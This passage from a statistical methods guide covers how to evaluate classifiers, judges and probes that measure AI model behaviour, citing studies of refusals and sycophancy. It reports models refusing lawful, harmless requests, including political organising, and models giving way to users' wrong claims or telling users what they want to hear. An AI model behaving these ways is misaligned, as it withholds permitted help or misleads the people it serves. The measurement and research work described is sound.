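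A sample used to check for classification errors must include some cases where the classifiers agree, because classifiers often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automatic judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven datasets that used graded scales. Shared errors could explain this pattern, but so could noisy human labels. A sample containing only disagreements would miss any shared errors.

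For a rare behaviour, another good design is to label every flagged response and a random sample of the rest. In the running example, the classifier flags about 203 of the 4,000 responses. Checking all of them removes the false positives and leaves only the missed refusals to estimate. The table compares this design with others, assuming that errors are independent and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 for both models. In the designs based on 600 random prompts, humans label both models' responses.

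| Design | Human labels | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People label every response | 4,000 | 0.45 |
| 600 random prompts, judge ignored | 1,200 | 0.82 |
| The same labels with Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 1,200 | 0.93 |
| The same labels with PPI | 1,200 | 0.85 |
| The same labels with PPI++ | 1,200 | 0.69 |
| Every flagged response, plus 500 unflagged ones per model | about 1,200 | 0.54 |

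Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse here than ignoring the judge. The judge mislabels more than 2% of each model's responses, so its mistakes affect about 4% of prompts, roughly the share on which the models truly differ. The last design is the best use of 1,200 labels, but its unflagged sample would contain only about four missed refusals, each with a weight of almost four. The normal approximation is therefore poor, and the interval should come from a simulation or an exact method.

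### More human labels or more judged responses

Judged responses are cheap, but their benefit is limited by how well the judge's labels predict the human ones. For PPI++, the variance of the difference is approximately

Var(*D*) × [1/*n* + (1/*m* − 1/*n*)(1 − ρ²)]

where *n* is the number of prompts with judged responses, *m* is the number that people have also labelled, and ρ is the correlation between the judged and human differences on a prompt. In the running example ρ² is 0.41. With 600 human-labelled prompts, raising the number of judged prompts from 2,000 to infinity would lower the standard error only from 0.69 to 0.63 points. Labelling another 600 of the original prompts would lower it to 0.53.

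Even with unlimited judged responses, detecting a one-point difference with 80% power would take about 1,840 human-labelled prompts, compared with 3,130 without a judge. A better judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.999, would raise ρ² to 0.87 and reduce the number to about 400, provided that it labelled a very large number of other prompts. Collecting more judged responses is worthwhile when the judge is nearly perfect or when few prompts have been judged so far. Otherwise, collecting more human labels helps more.

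Lee and colleagues derive a similar limit for the Rogan–Gladen correction of a single rate. At a true rate of 50%, with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than the human labels alone, even with unlimited judged responses. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A pilot of a few hundred human-labelled prompts gives a first estimate of ρ. If the behaviour is rare, a random pilot would contain too few refusals, so the pilot should oversample flagged responses and reweight them to their original share.

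## Why classifiers tuned on large effects fail on new cohorts

The corrections in the previous section need human labels from the cohort under study. Researchers often instead tune a classifier on a source cohort in which the behaviour is strong, such as responses from a model trained to flatter. They then freeze its parameters and threshold and apply it to a target cohort, where the behaviour may be faint. The frozen classifier can work very well on the source cohort and be nearly useless on the target, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

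### Ranking cases and flagging them

Suppose a classifier gives every case a score, where a case might be a single response or a pair of responses to matched prompts. Unaffected cases have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Affected cases in the source cohort score 3 points higher on average, with the same spread. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.5 gives a sensitivity and a specificity of

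Φ(1.5) = 93%

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

In the target cohort the behaviour is milder, and affected cases score only 1 point higher on average than unaffected ones. Most affected cases now fall below the threshold, so sensitivity drops to Φ(1 − 1.5) = 31%. Specificity stays at 93%. If 10% of cases are affected, the classifier correctly flags 3.1% of the cohort and wrongly flags 6.0%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are affected, is 34%.

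The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common measure of ranking quality, falls much less, from 0.98 to 0.76. The AUC is the probability that a random affected case scores higher than a random unaffected one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. In this model it equals Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the shift between the two groups. The scores still contain useful information, but the AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so it can't show that 1.5 has become a bad one. If researchers report only the AUC on a new cohort, a failing classifier can look usable.

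The frozen threshold also makes differences between models harder to detect. Youden's index, the factor by which a classifier multiplies a true difference in prevalence, drops from 0.87 in the source cohort to 0.24 in the new one. If 10% of one model's cases and 11% of another's are affected, the flagged shares differ by only 0.24 percentage points. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 225,000 cases per model in separate samples, compared with about 14,700 if every label were correct. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help if it uses error rates from the source cohort. When 10% of cases are affected and 9.1% are flagged, it would estimate a prevalence of 2.8%.

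### What can change between cohorts

The worked model combines a weaker effect with a low prevalence. The table shows these changes separately and adds a third, a rise in all scores. The starting point is a source cohort in which half of the cases are affected.

| Target cohort | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 93% | 93% | 0.98 | 93% |
| Prevalence falls to 10% | 93% | 93% | 0.98 | 61% |
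| Shift falls from 3 to 1 | 31% | 93% | 0.76 | 82% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 98% | 84% | 0.98 | 86% |
| Shift falls to 1 and prevalence to 10% | 31% | 93% | 0.76 | 34% |

Lower prevalence reduces only precision, because the same false-positive rate applies to many more unaffected cases. A weaker effect reduces sensitivity and ranking quality, and no choice of threshold can fully compensate.

When all scores rise together, the ranking stays the same but more unaffected cases cross the threshold. This could happen if a new model writes longer answers and the classifier gives long answers higher scores. Even if the new model never showed the behaviour, the classifier would flag 16% of its cases instead of 7%, and anyone comparing two models would see a nine-point difference in behaviour that doesn't exist.

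A classifier may also rely on a signal specific to the source cohort. Suppose 2 of the 3 points of separation come from a phrase that only the source model uses when it flatters. On a target model that doesn't use this phrase, the separation falls to 1 point and every figure is the same as for a weaker effect, although the behaviour may be as strong as before. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, so someone has to read the responses the classifier missed.

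### The spectrum effect

In diagnostic medicine, a change in a test's accuracy that comes from a different mix of patients is called the spectrum effect. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the problem in 1978. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein linked to bowel cancer. The test looked excellent in initial studies of patients with advanced cancer, but it missed many more cancers at earlier stages. Accuracy also depends on who is in the comparison group, because healthy volunteers are easier to tell apart from cancer patients than people who have similar symptoms but another illness.

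A source cohort of blatant flattery and plainly neutral answers is like a diagnostic test study that compares patients with advanced cancer to healthy volunteers. The sensitivity and specificity measured on that cohort may be correct for it and still not apply to a cohort full of borderline responses.

Training that makes a behaviour rarer may also make the remaining cases milder, as in the last row of the table. Sensitivity can then fall along with precision, although introductory accounts often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test and precision as the only figure that depends on prevalence.

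### BeliefScope's design

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) tested frozen rules on simulated cohorts with known effect strengths and prevalences. The simulations build on an experimental design for separating answer changes caused by new evidence from those caused by pressure from someone who wants a particular conclusion.

In one scenario, a model judges whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The evidence prompt adds a laboratory result that shows a dangerous bacterium, while its control adds only an administrative note. In the pressure prompt, the clinic director wants antibiotics prescribed that day, while in its control the director only asks to hear the final decision. Combining each evidence version with each pressure version gives four prompts. The model responds with a probability from 0 to 100, a choice (oppose, uncertain or support), or an action on a five-level scale.

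The pressure response is the average effect of adding pressure, without and with the evidence:

*P* = ½[τ(*E*₀*P*₁, *E*₀*P*₀) + τ(*E*₁*P*₁, *E*₁*P*₀)]

The subscript 1 marks the active version of a factor, and 0 marks its control. τ measures how far the response moves towards the favoured conclusion. For a probability, τ is the difference between the averages. For a choice or an action, it is the share of response pairs that move towards the conclusion minus the share that move away. The evidence response swaps the roles of the two factors.

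Guo and Cui first checked whether the design could recover effects that they had built into artificial data. Leaving out random noise, their equations are

*b* = *z* + α(*w* − *z*) + γ*s*

*x* = *b* + λ*s*

Here *z* is the initial judgement, *w* the judgement that the evidence supports, *b* the judgement after pressure, and *x* the answer given. *s* is the direction of the pressure, α is the uptake of evidence, γ is the effect of pressure on the judgement, and λ is pressure's additional effect on the answer. A simulated model that says what the user wants without believing it has a small γ and a large λ.

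With 100 artificial items, the method estimated a true γ of 0.8 as 0.797 and a true λ of 0.1 as 0.094. When the researchers swapped the two values, it estimated γ as 0.118 and λ as 0.807. The estimates were close but slightly biased. The three estimates of α were between 0.967 and 0.975, and none of their 95% intervals included the true value of 1.

This accuracy depends on the full design. Without a measurement of the intermediate judgement *b*, an analyst can estimate only the sum of γ and λ. If the pressure always points in one direction, the analyst can't separate following the user from a general reaction to pressure. If the evidence differs between the prompts with and without pressure, the estimated pressure effect is biased, and the bias grows with that difference.

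### Frozen rules on simulated cohorts

Those estimates are averages over many items. Deciding which individual cases are affected is harder. Guo and Cui tested this on what they call semi-synthetic cohorts, which are simulations with more realistic noise and variation. They added an effect to the action responses of the affected cases, averaging 0.82 in the strong setting and 0.50 in the moderate one, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between cases in both. These effects are on a different scale from the shifts of 3 and 1 in the worked model.

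For each condition, the researchers calibrated a rule on source cohorts and fixed it before using any target labels. They then applied it to six independently generated target cohorts. The table shows how they built these cohorts and the main limits each had to meet.

| Effect | Prevalence | Cases | Missing data | Minimum precision | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Maximum prevalence error |
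|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (reference) | 50% | 64 | 25% | none | 0.90 | 0.90 | none |
| Strong | 25% | 96 | 25% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Strong | 10% | 160 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Moderate | 25% | 128 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 10% | 200 | 40% | none | none | none | none |

Two further criteria limited how much scores could worsen. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises precision across all thresholds, could fall by at most 0.05 for strong effects and 0.07 for moderate ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, could rise by at most 0.03 and 0.04 respectively. The reference cohorts also needed an AUC of at least 0.95 and a Brier score of at most 0.06. A cohort passed only if it met every criterion that applied.

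Strong effects were still easy to distinguish when prevalence fell from 25% to 10%, so rarity alone was not the main obstacle. With moderate effects, the ranking of cases could stay informative even after the frozen rule began to fail the criteria, despite the looser limits. When the effect was both moderate and rare, ranking and acceptance both got worse. The worked model also has a respectable AUC but a threshold that fails.

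The last condition is the weakest evidence. It has more missing data than the others, so rarity may not be the only reason for the decline. Guo and Cui also treat it as exploratory and set no mandatory limits for it in advance, so they had no fixed standard for saying that acceptance deteriorated there.

Small cohorts also make the pass-or-fail results noisy. In the strong setting with 10% prevalence, each cohort has about 16 affected cases, and a rule must find at least 12 to pass. A rule with a true sensitivity of 80% would miss that target by chance about one time in five. Even if a rule passed in all six cohorts, the exact 95% interval for its true pass rate would extend down to 54%.

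Guo and Cui also don't report the effect strength or prevalence in the source cohorts. If these matched the target cohorts in each condition, then even rules tuned on moderate effects did poorly on moderate effects. The study is therefore stronger evidence that weak effects make case-by-case classification unreliable than that tuning on strong effects causes the failures.

Simulated cohorts can't show how real cohorts differ, because they contain only the differences that someone programmed. The simulations here vary effect strength, prevalence, cohort size and missing data, but they don't include a new model that writes in another style or declines requests with different phrases. Every affected case in a cohort also receives nearly the same effect, whereas real residual behaviour probably ranges from barely noticeable to blatant. Nobody knows which real behavioural change would correspond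 to an effect of 0.50. A rule that fails in simulation is unlikely to do better on real models, but one that passes still has to be tested on them.

### Frozen classifiers on new models

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) found that classifiers trained on one real model's behaviour failed severely on other models. They had Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a simple grid world, each with one of four motivations, such as wealth or safety, and one of nine belief systems, from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". They trained classifiers to identify both from the record of a game, then applied them unchanged to games played by three other models.

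| Model playing the characters | Belief system identified | Motivation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (source) | 34.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 25% |

The drop in the motivation column is more instructive because it happened even though the classifier had been almost perfect on the source model. The researchers write that identification of belief systems fell to chance on all three new models, but their own results for Qwen and Mistral, from 1,080 games each, are about five and eleven standard errors above chance.

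A change in background style, or the classifier's reliance on wording specific to the source model, fits the larger Llama model's results better than a weaker effect does. The larger model's questions during the game averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the source model, and the classifier labelled 99% of its games "lawful good". A blind judge found that it played its characters as coherently and faithfully as the others, so poor acting doesn't seem to be the cause. A technical fault is also unlikely, because the classifier worked normally when Starace and Soule ran games by the source model through the same procedure.

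The study may understate the problem for residual behaviour, because the researchers trained the classifier and tested its transfer only on games in which the model acted sufficiently in character. This filter removed many of the ambiguous cases that the spectrum effect concerns.

Transfer was much better in Cao's (2026) study of coding agents, *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*. The study used a predictor that processes the early steps of an agent's attempt to fix a software bug and predicts success or failure once its confidence reaches 95%. For each of ten models, Cao trained the predictor on the other nine and tested it on the remaining one. Across all ten models, its success predictions had an average confidence of 96.6% and were right 94.6% of the time.

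The good average hid a large error for one model. When the predictor forecast success for GPT-5 mini, it was right only 78.3% of the time, 18.6 points less than its confidence implied. Cao tested whether the model's lower success rate explained this by adding

ln{[π_t/(1 − π_t)] / [π_s/(1 − π_s)]}

to the log-odds of each success prediction, where π_s and π_t are the success rates in the source and target cohorts. This standard correction for prevalence reduced the error only to 14.2 points.

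The overall error for failure predictions fell further, from 10.6 to 4.2 points, but the published counts imply that nearly all of the fall came from one model. Every test run by Gemini 3 Pro had succeeded, so all 25 of its failure predictions were wrong, and a correction that used the true success rate removed them automatically. For Claude Opus 4.6, the error fell only from 11.1 to 10.5 points.

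To test whether such errors were widespread, Cao left out two models at a time and applied the same predictor to both. The median difference between their corrected errors was 1.8 points for success predictions and 3.9 for failure predictions, both below the 5-point limit set in advance. GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 had large errors whichever other model was left out with them. However, these repetitions reused the same runs of each model, and a second benchmark did not confirm either error. On that benchmark, one prediction type produced no decisions, and the other did not meet the criterion for a persistent error.

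The sizes of these errors don't carry over to refusal or sycophancy, because success at a coding task isn't a behavioural tendency. But comparing models requires a classifier that works on each one, and good average performance over ten models doesn't guarantee that.

### Frozen probes on new questions

A probe can fail on a new set of questions even when the model is the same. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using its internal activations before it wrote anything. Kazei then applied each probe without retraining to two other question sets and compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common outcome.

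For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their own question sets and by 15.2 points on the others, keeping about 81% of the margin. For Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, the transferred probes did worse on average than the baseline. Gemma had the largest average margin on the source questions but the worst result on new ones, so success on the source questions was a poor guide to transfer. Kazei suggests that Llama's factuality training may explain the difference, but the study didn't vary the training of a single model. We also can't tell from accuracy margins whether the probes stopped ranking the answers correctly or only needed a new threshold.

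Kazei provides a useful check for signals specific to the source. In one question set, Qwen refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mention a year. A classifier that sees only the question could therefore predict many of the refusals without access to the model. Kazei trained several of these text classifiers and counted only how much a probe outperformed the best one. On questions that the model either refused or answered wrongly, the advantage was 7.4 points for Qwen, 16.3 for Gemma and 2.2 for Llama. Llama's advantage is within the variation between test runs.

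A probe that predicts better than the text does may still fail to transfer. Qwen usually began its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten words most strongly associated with the refusal probe's direction were all forms of "as". The probe seems to detect that opening, so it might miss refusals from a retrained version that begins them differently. Kazei didn't test the refusal probe on new question sets, only the correctness probes.

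### Does a surviving signal show residual behaviour?

The closest match to the problem of residual sycophancy is an informal series of blog posts about one model, Qwen3-8B. *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* reports that training the model to agree with wrong claims raised its overall sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467. Preference training on pairs of honest and sycophantic answers then reduced the score to 0.268, but the model still agreed with users' wrong suggestions 44.7% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the original model.

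The developer also trained probes on the sycophantic model's activations and applied them unchanged to the repaired model. The average AUC was 0.815 on the sycophantic model, 0.677 on the repaired model, and 0.611 on the original model, which had never received the sycophancy training. Only the difference of 0.066 between the last two can be evidence that some effect of that training remained after the repair. The rest of the repaired model's score above chance may reflect sycophancy that the original model already had, or questions that any version of the model is likely to answer by agreeing.

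That difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. In a follow-up, *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, the developer used a different version of the sycophantic model and fewer prompts, and the AUC on the original model was 0.661, a change of 0.05 from the first post. The follow-up also reports 0.784 for ordinary preference training from an earlier round of tests, far above the 0.677 in the first post.

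Even a reliable signal would not show how often the behaviour occurs. An AUC measures how well a probe's scores separate prompts that produce sycophantic answers from those that don't, regardless of how many there are of each. In the follow-up, two repaired models had almost the same sycophancy scores, 0.166 and 0.169, but the frozen probes averaged AUCs of 0.701 on the first and 0.651 on the second. The best new probes trained on each model reached 0.877 and 0.731. The sycophantic model's own best probe reached 0.853, so the least sycophantic model had the clearest internal signal. A model may represent the difference between honesty and flattery clearly and use it to stay honest.

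A frozen probe's failure also doesn't show that the activations have lost the information. In each of five models, the developer removed the direction that the best probe used and trained new probes on what was left. In four of the models, the new probes recovered at least 92% of the original AUC, so the activations still contained the same distinction along other directions.

The first post also describes a relearning test, in which the repaired model took only five training steps to become as sycophantic as the original model did after 50. This suggests that the behaviour could return easily, which matters if someone plans to retrain the model. But the repaired model had already been trained on the same sycophantic data, so the fast relearning may partly reflect memorised examples. Neither the probes nor the relearning test can replace measuring the repaired model's responses.

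### Recalibration on target labels

Labels from the target cohort solve some of these problems. If all scores have risen by 0.5, moving the threshold from 1.5 to 2 restores sensitivity and specificity to 93%. About 400 cases known to be unaffected are enough to estimate the new background average to within 0.1 points. These cases should come from the target model, since they are used to measure how its ordinary responses score.

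Lower prevalence also calls for a higher threshold if missed cases and false alarms are equally bad. With a shift of 3 and a prevalence of 10%, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is 2.23. Precision rises from 61% to 87%, while sensitivity falls from 93% to 78%. But researchers need to know the prevalence to choose this threshold, and that is often what they are trying to find out.

Recalibration can't repair a weak signal. With a shift of 1, the best balanced threshold is 0.5, which gives a sensitivity and specificity of 69%. At 10% prevalence, four out of five flagged cases would be false positives. The labels are still useful for measuring how poor the classifier is, but 200 random labels would include only about 20 affected cases, so the standard error of a 31% sensitivity would be about 10 percentage points.

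### Training on graded effect strengths

Another remedy is to include mild cases in the training data, which can help when they differ in kind from strong ones. For example, blatant sycophancy may combine agreement with lavish praise, and a classifier trained only on such responses may learn to detect the praise. Mild examples would force it to use the agreement itself. In the worked model, where a single score contains all the information, adding mild cases could only improve the threshold.

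Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, measured effect strength sentence by sentence in the written reasoning of four models. Each model finished its reasoning 20 times from just before a sentence and 20 times from just after it. Duszenko counted the sentence as committing the model to the user's mistake if the share of correct final answers fell by at least a chosen cut-off, then trained new probes at cut-offs from 10 to 50 percentage points.

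Accuracy fell from 82% at the 50-point cut-off to 72% at the 10-point one for the larger Qwen model, from 78% to 73% for the smaller one, and from 73% to 67% for Falcon. The Llama-based model stayed above 90% throughout. But each group also contains all the sentences with stronger effects, so these figures don't show how well the probes recognise weak effects alone. The labels near the lowest cut-off are also unreliable, since a change of 10 points is just two answers out of 20. Because Duszenko retrained the probes for every model and cut-off, the experiment doesn't test whether a frozen probe trained on strong effects would find weak ones.

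A related experiment replaced the categories with a continuous measure, the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's wrong answer. Linear models predicted 14% to 46% of its variance from the activations, and small neural networks predicted 48% to 74%. Predicting the strength of the effect avoids an arbitrary boundary between affected and unaffected cases, but researchers would still have to check that the predictions are accurate on a new model.

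### Comparing cohort averages

Researchers can often detect a small effect without identifying the affected cases. In the worked model, a shift of 1 in 10% of cases raises the cohort's average score by 0.1. The scores in this cohort have a variance of 1.09, compared with 1 in an unaffected group, so detecting the difference with 80% power takes

*n* = 2.80² × (1.09 + 1) / 0.1² ≈ 1,600

cases per group. Comparing the shares above the frozen threshold, 9.1% and 6.7%, would take about 1,950, because the threshold discards information. Both comparisons can succeed even though only a third of the flagged cases are truly affected. Guo and Cui take a similar approach with real models and rely mainly on patterns that recur across scenarios instead of classifying individual cases.

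Background changes affect the average more than the case-by-case results. If a new model's style raises every score by 0.1, the increase looks exactly like the effect. Researchers can partly guard against this by using matched prompts. They score each model's responses with and without pressure from the user, take the difference within each model, and compare the two differences. This cancels out a style change that shifts scores equally in both conditions, but a change that appears only under pressure would still distort the comparison. With four separate groups of responses, detecting the same effect takes about 3,200 cases in each group, or fewer if the scores of matched responses are correlated.

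A rare strong effect and a common weak one can produce the same average score or behaviour rate. Researchers can tell them apart by looking at the upper tail of the scores and collecting repeated responses to the highest-scoring prompts.

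## Choosing models, prompt families and test conditions

Suppose a retrained model refuses harmless requests one percentage point less often than its predecessor. Someone might conclude that the retrained model refuses less, that the training method reduces refusals, or that models trained this way generally refuse less. Testing both models on more prompts strengthens only the first conclusion.

### What a study has to repeat

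| Claim | What the study has to sample |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint B refuses less often than checkpoint A | Prompts |
| A training method reduces refusals | Training runs, starting models and prompts |
| One class of models refuses less often than another | Models from each class, and prompts |

If a claim concerns two particular checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters), researchers sample only the prompts, and a paired test such as McNemar's is enough. But a training method may reduce refusals in one starting model and not in another, so a claim about the method needs several starting models and several training runs. In statistics, the unit of replication is whatever the claim requires researchers to repeat.

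Let the true effect vary between models with a standard deviation of τ, and let *s* be the standard error of each model's estimate due to the limited number of prompts. If these errors are independent, the average over *M* models has a standard error of √((τ² + *s*²)/*M*). Detecting an average effect of δ with 80% power then takes

*M* = 2.80² × (τ² + *s*²) / δ²

If τ is 1.5 points and δ is one point, this gives about 18 models even when *s* is zero, meaning that each model answers an unlimited number of prompts. With 2,000 prompts per model and the standard error of 0.45 points from the running example, it takes 20 models, and with 200 prompts per model it takes 34. The true numbers are about two higher because τ has to be estimated. A study of five models couldn't reliably detect an average effect below 1.9 points, however many prompts it used. If effects are normally distributed with these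 values of τ and δ, a quarter of the models would show an effect in the opposite direction to the average.

### A refusal study with four models

The same contrast can be significant for one claim and not for another. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities on 18 topics. Some requests involved organising other people, and others involved only research and writing. The four main Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of the organising requests and 32.6% of the research and writing requests, a difference of 27.1 points. For apolitical activities, such as a charity book drive, organising raised the refusal rate by only about 8 points. The effect of organising was therefore 18.8 points larger for political activities.

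The p-value for this contrast is 0.037 with standard errors clustered by topic and 0.26 with standard errors clustered by model. Clustering by topic addresses whether these four models would behave similarly on other topics, and they probably would. Four models are too few to tell whether other Chinese-developed models would do the same, which is the question clustering by model addresses. A claim about other models and other topics would have to allow for both kinds of variation.

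Four models can be enough if the effect is very large and consistent. The same models refused 86.1% of requests about China and 24.0% of otherwise identical requests about foreign countries, a difference with a p-value below 0.001 even with clustering by model. That p-value comes from a wild bootstrap, which can produce values that are too small when there are so few clusters, but a 62-point difference is large enough to allow for considerable error.

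Liu and colleagues also compared these four models with four developed in the United States. The Chinese-developed models refused more, and the gap was 18.4 points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about 17 gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the estimate fell to −0.9 points, so the result depends on two of the eight models and can't support a claim about a whole class of models.

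Researchers sometimes cluster standard errors by prompt even when their claim is about developers. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals on biological research prompts, does this when it estimates a separate effect for Anthropic's models. It defends the choice by noting that prompts account for only 2.2% of the variance in refusals, but that figure doesn't show how much models from the same company differ. The resulting confidence interval is suitable for predicting how the tested models would respond to other prompts, but it is probably too narrow for a claim about Anthropic's models in general.

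### Training runs and matched controls

Two runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds produce different models. The seed determines the order of the training examples and any random starting values, and small early differences can grow during training. Suppose refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The difference between one run with a new method and one run without it then has a standard error of about one point, not counting any error from the prompts. Detecting a true difference of one point takes about eight runs of each kind. A developer with only one run of each can still compare the two checkpoints, but can't attribute a one-point difference to the method.

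The comparison also needs a suitable control. If a model receives extra training to reduce sycophancy, a copy given the same amount of training on neutral data is a better control than the original model, because any extra training might change the behaviour. For published models, researchers usually have to settle for comparing a base model with the version its developer trained to follow instructions.

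*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) used such pairs to study 56 checkpoints from six model families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning could make small models more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but it usually made large ones less likely to. The average effect therefore depends on the study's mix of small and large models. "Instruction tuning" also covers each developer's whole training process, so these pairs can't isolate the effect of one method.

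Many of the 56 checkpoints share a developer, training data or even a base model, so they are not independent. The confidence intervals for the effects of different kinds of pressure account only for variation in the choice of questions and false answers. De Marez and colleagues acknowledge that these intervals don't extend to unseen models.

Prompts need matched controls too. In the China experiment, Liu and colleagues changed only the city names and the word for the government. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined when the cities were Chinese. The refusal rate for a third version with invented cities was 28.5%, close to the 24.0% for foreign ones, so unfamiliar place names can't explain the effect of mentioning China. Comparison models matter as well. The US-developed models refused 22.9% of requests about China and none about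 other countries, so this sensitivity is not unique to Chinese developers.

### Which items and models are eligible

Sycophancy studies usually keep only items that the model answers correctly without pressure. De Marez and colleagues presented each question with its correct answer *a* and a plausible false answer *b*. They measured the model's preference for the truth as

*S* = log *P*(*a*) − log *P*(*b*)

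Let *S*₀ be this preference under a neutral prompt and *S*ₜ the preference under pressure. An item was eligible for a model if *S*₀ was positive and the model had answered the question correctly, without options, in at least one of 20 attempts. Half of the retained questions had at least 19 correct attempts, well above this minimum.

The answer flips when *S*ₜ is negative, that is, when pressure lowers the preference by more than *S*₀. Suppose pressure lowers it by 1.5 in two models. A model that starts at 2 keeps its answer and one that starts at 1 gives way, although both are equally sensitive to pressure. The researchers separate the two influences by splitting the difference between models 1 and 2:

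*S*ₜ⁽²⁾ − *S*ₜ⁽¹⁾ = [*S*₀⁽²⁾ − *S*₀⁽¹⁾] + [Δ*S*⁽²⁾ − Δ*S*⁽¹⁾]

Here Δ*S* is *S*ₜ − *S*₀. The first bracket is the difference in initial preference and the second is the difference in sensitivity. Instruction tuning acted mainly by strengthening the initial preference for the truth, which a change in the flip rate alone could not have shown.

Applying a knowledge filter to each model separately can create a false difference between them. Suppose 1,000 easy items pass the filter for model A, and the same 1,000 plus 500 hard ones pass for model B. Both models flip on 10% of the easy items, and B also flips on 40% of the hard ones. B's overall flip rate is then 20% and A's is 10%, even though their flip rates are the same on the items they share. De Marez and colleagues avoid this in their paired analysis by using only the items that pass for both models. Their result therefore describes only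 those items, which tend to be easy when one of the models is weak.

Eligibility must not depend on the outcome that the study measures. The researchers' filter meets this requirement because it uses only neutral prompts. But they also summarise each model by its highest flip rate under any kind of pressure, which tends to be too high because the highest measured rate is often one that chance has raised. If two kinds of pressure have the same true rate and each measurement has an independent error of 3 points, the higher of the two will be 1.7 points too high on average. The study averages the maximum over bootstrap samples, which makes it less variable but doesn't remove this bias.

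The same problem arises when researchers select checkpoints. If ten checkpoints all refuse 4% of harmless requests, and each is tested on 2,000 prompts with independent errors, the lowest measured rate will average about 3.3%. A researcher who picks that checkpoint and compares its measured rate with an older model's 4% will see a false improvement of about 0.7 points. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes the bias.

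### Floor and ceiling effects

A behaviour rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move in one direction. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or invented, then had a simulated user contradict each answer. GPT-4.1 called 92.5% of the reviews genuine at first and 96.5% after the contradiction. Claude 3.5 Haiku's share rose from 64.5% to 78.5%. GPT-4.1 had the smallest increase of the six models in percentage points but the largest in log-odds (0.80, compared with 0.70 for Haiku).

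The study is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about these models. Jittham reports an average increase of 12.8 points, but the six increases average 11.2. If the first answers were as accurate as in the baseline test, the reported answer changes would lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported drop is 6.3.

A floor can have the same effect on refusals. Liu and colleagues describe the effect of organising requests as roughly twice as large in Chinese-developed models as in US-developed ones (27.1 percentage points against 14.5). But the US-developed models started from a refusal rate of only 0.5%. Organising multiplied the odds of refusal by about 3 in the Chinese-developed models and by about 35 in the US-developed ones. The estimate of 35 is very imprecise because it depends on a baseline of about two refusals, but the comparison clearly changes when the effect is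 measured in odds instead of percentage points.

Log-odds are better than percentage points for judging whether two models shifted by a similar amount from different starting points. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the results, and include prompts on which the models' rates are well away from 0% and 100%.

### Opposite effects that cancel

Large effects in opposite directions can average out to almost zero. Guo and Cui tested real models with 36 families of prompts, each built around one scenario. In half of the families, the evidence and the pressure favoured a proposition, such as giving a patient antibiotics, and in the other half they opposed it. In both halves, they counted movement towards the conclusion that the evidence and pressure favoured as positive.

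When Llama 3.1-8B had to state a probability from 0 to 100, new evidence moved it towards the supported conclusion by an average of only 0.6 points (95% interval −7.8 to 9.0). The effect tended to be positive in prompt families where the evidence supported the proposition and negative in many where the evidence opposed it, so the model often raised its stated probability whichever way the evidence pointed. It may have been rating the strength of the evidence instead of the probability of the proposition.

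The balanced design made this pattern visible, because the same tendency would have looked like an appropriate response to evidence if all 36 families had favoured their propositions. The result also depended on the answer format. When Llama chose between "oppose", "uncertain" and "support", the average effect of evidence was positive in both halves.

Effects can also cancel out when results are averaged across models. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models played 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemma games, each model against a copy of itself. Each player in this game does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which in standard game theory shouldn't change how anyone plays. Cooperation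 changed substantially, often in opposite directions in different models, so the average curve didn't match any of the five.

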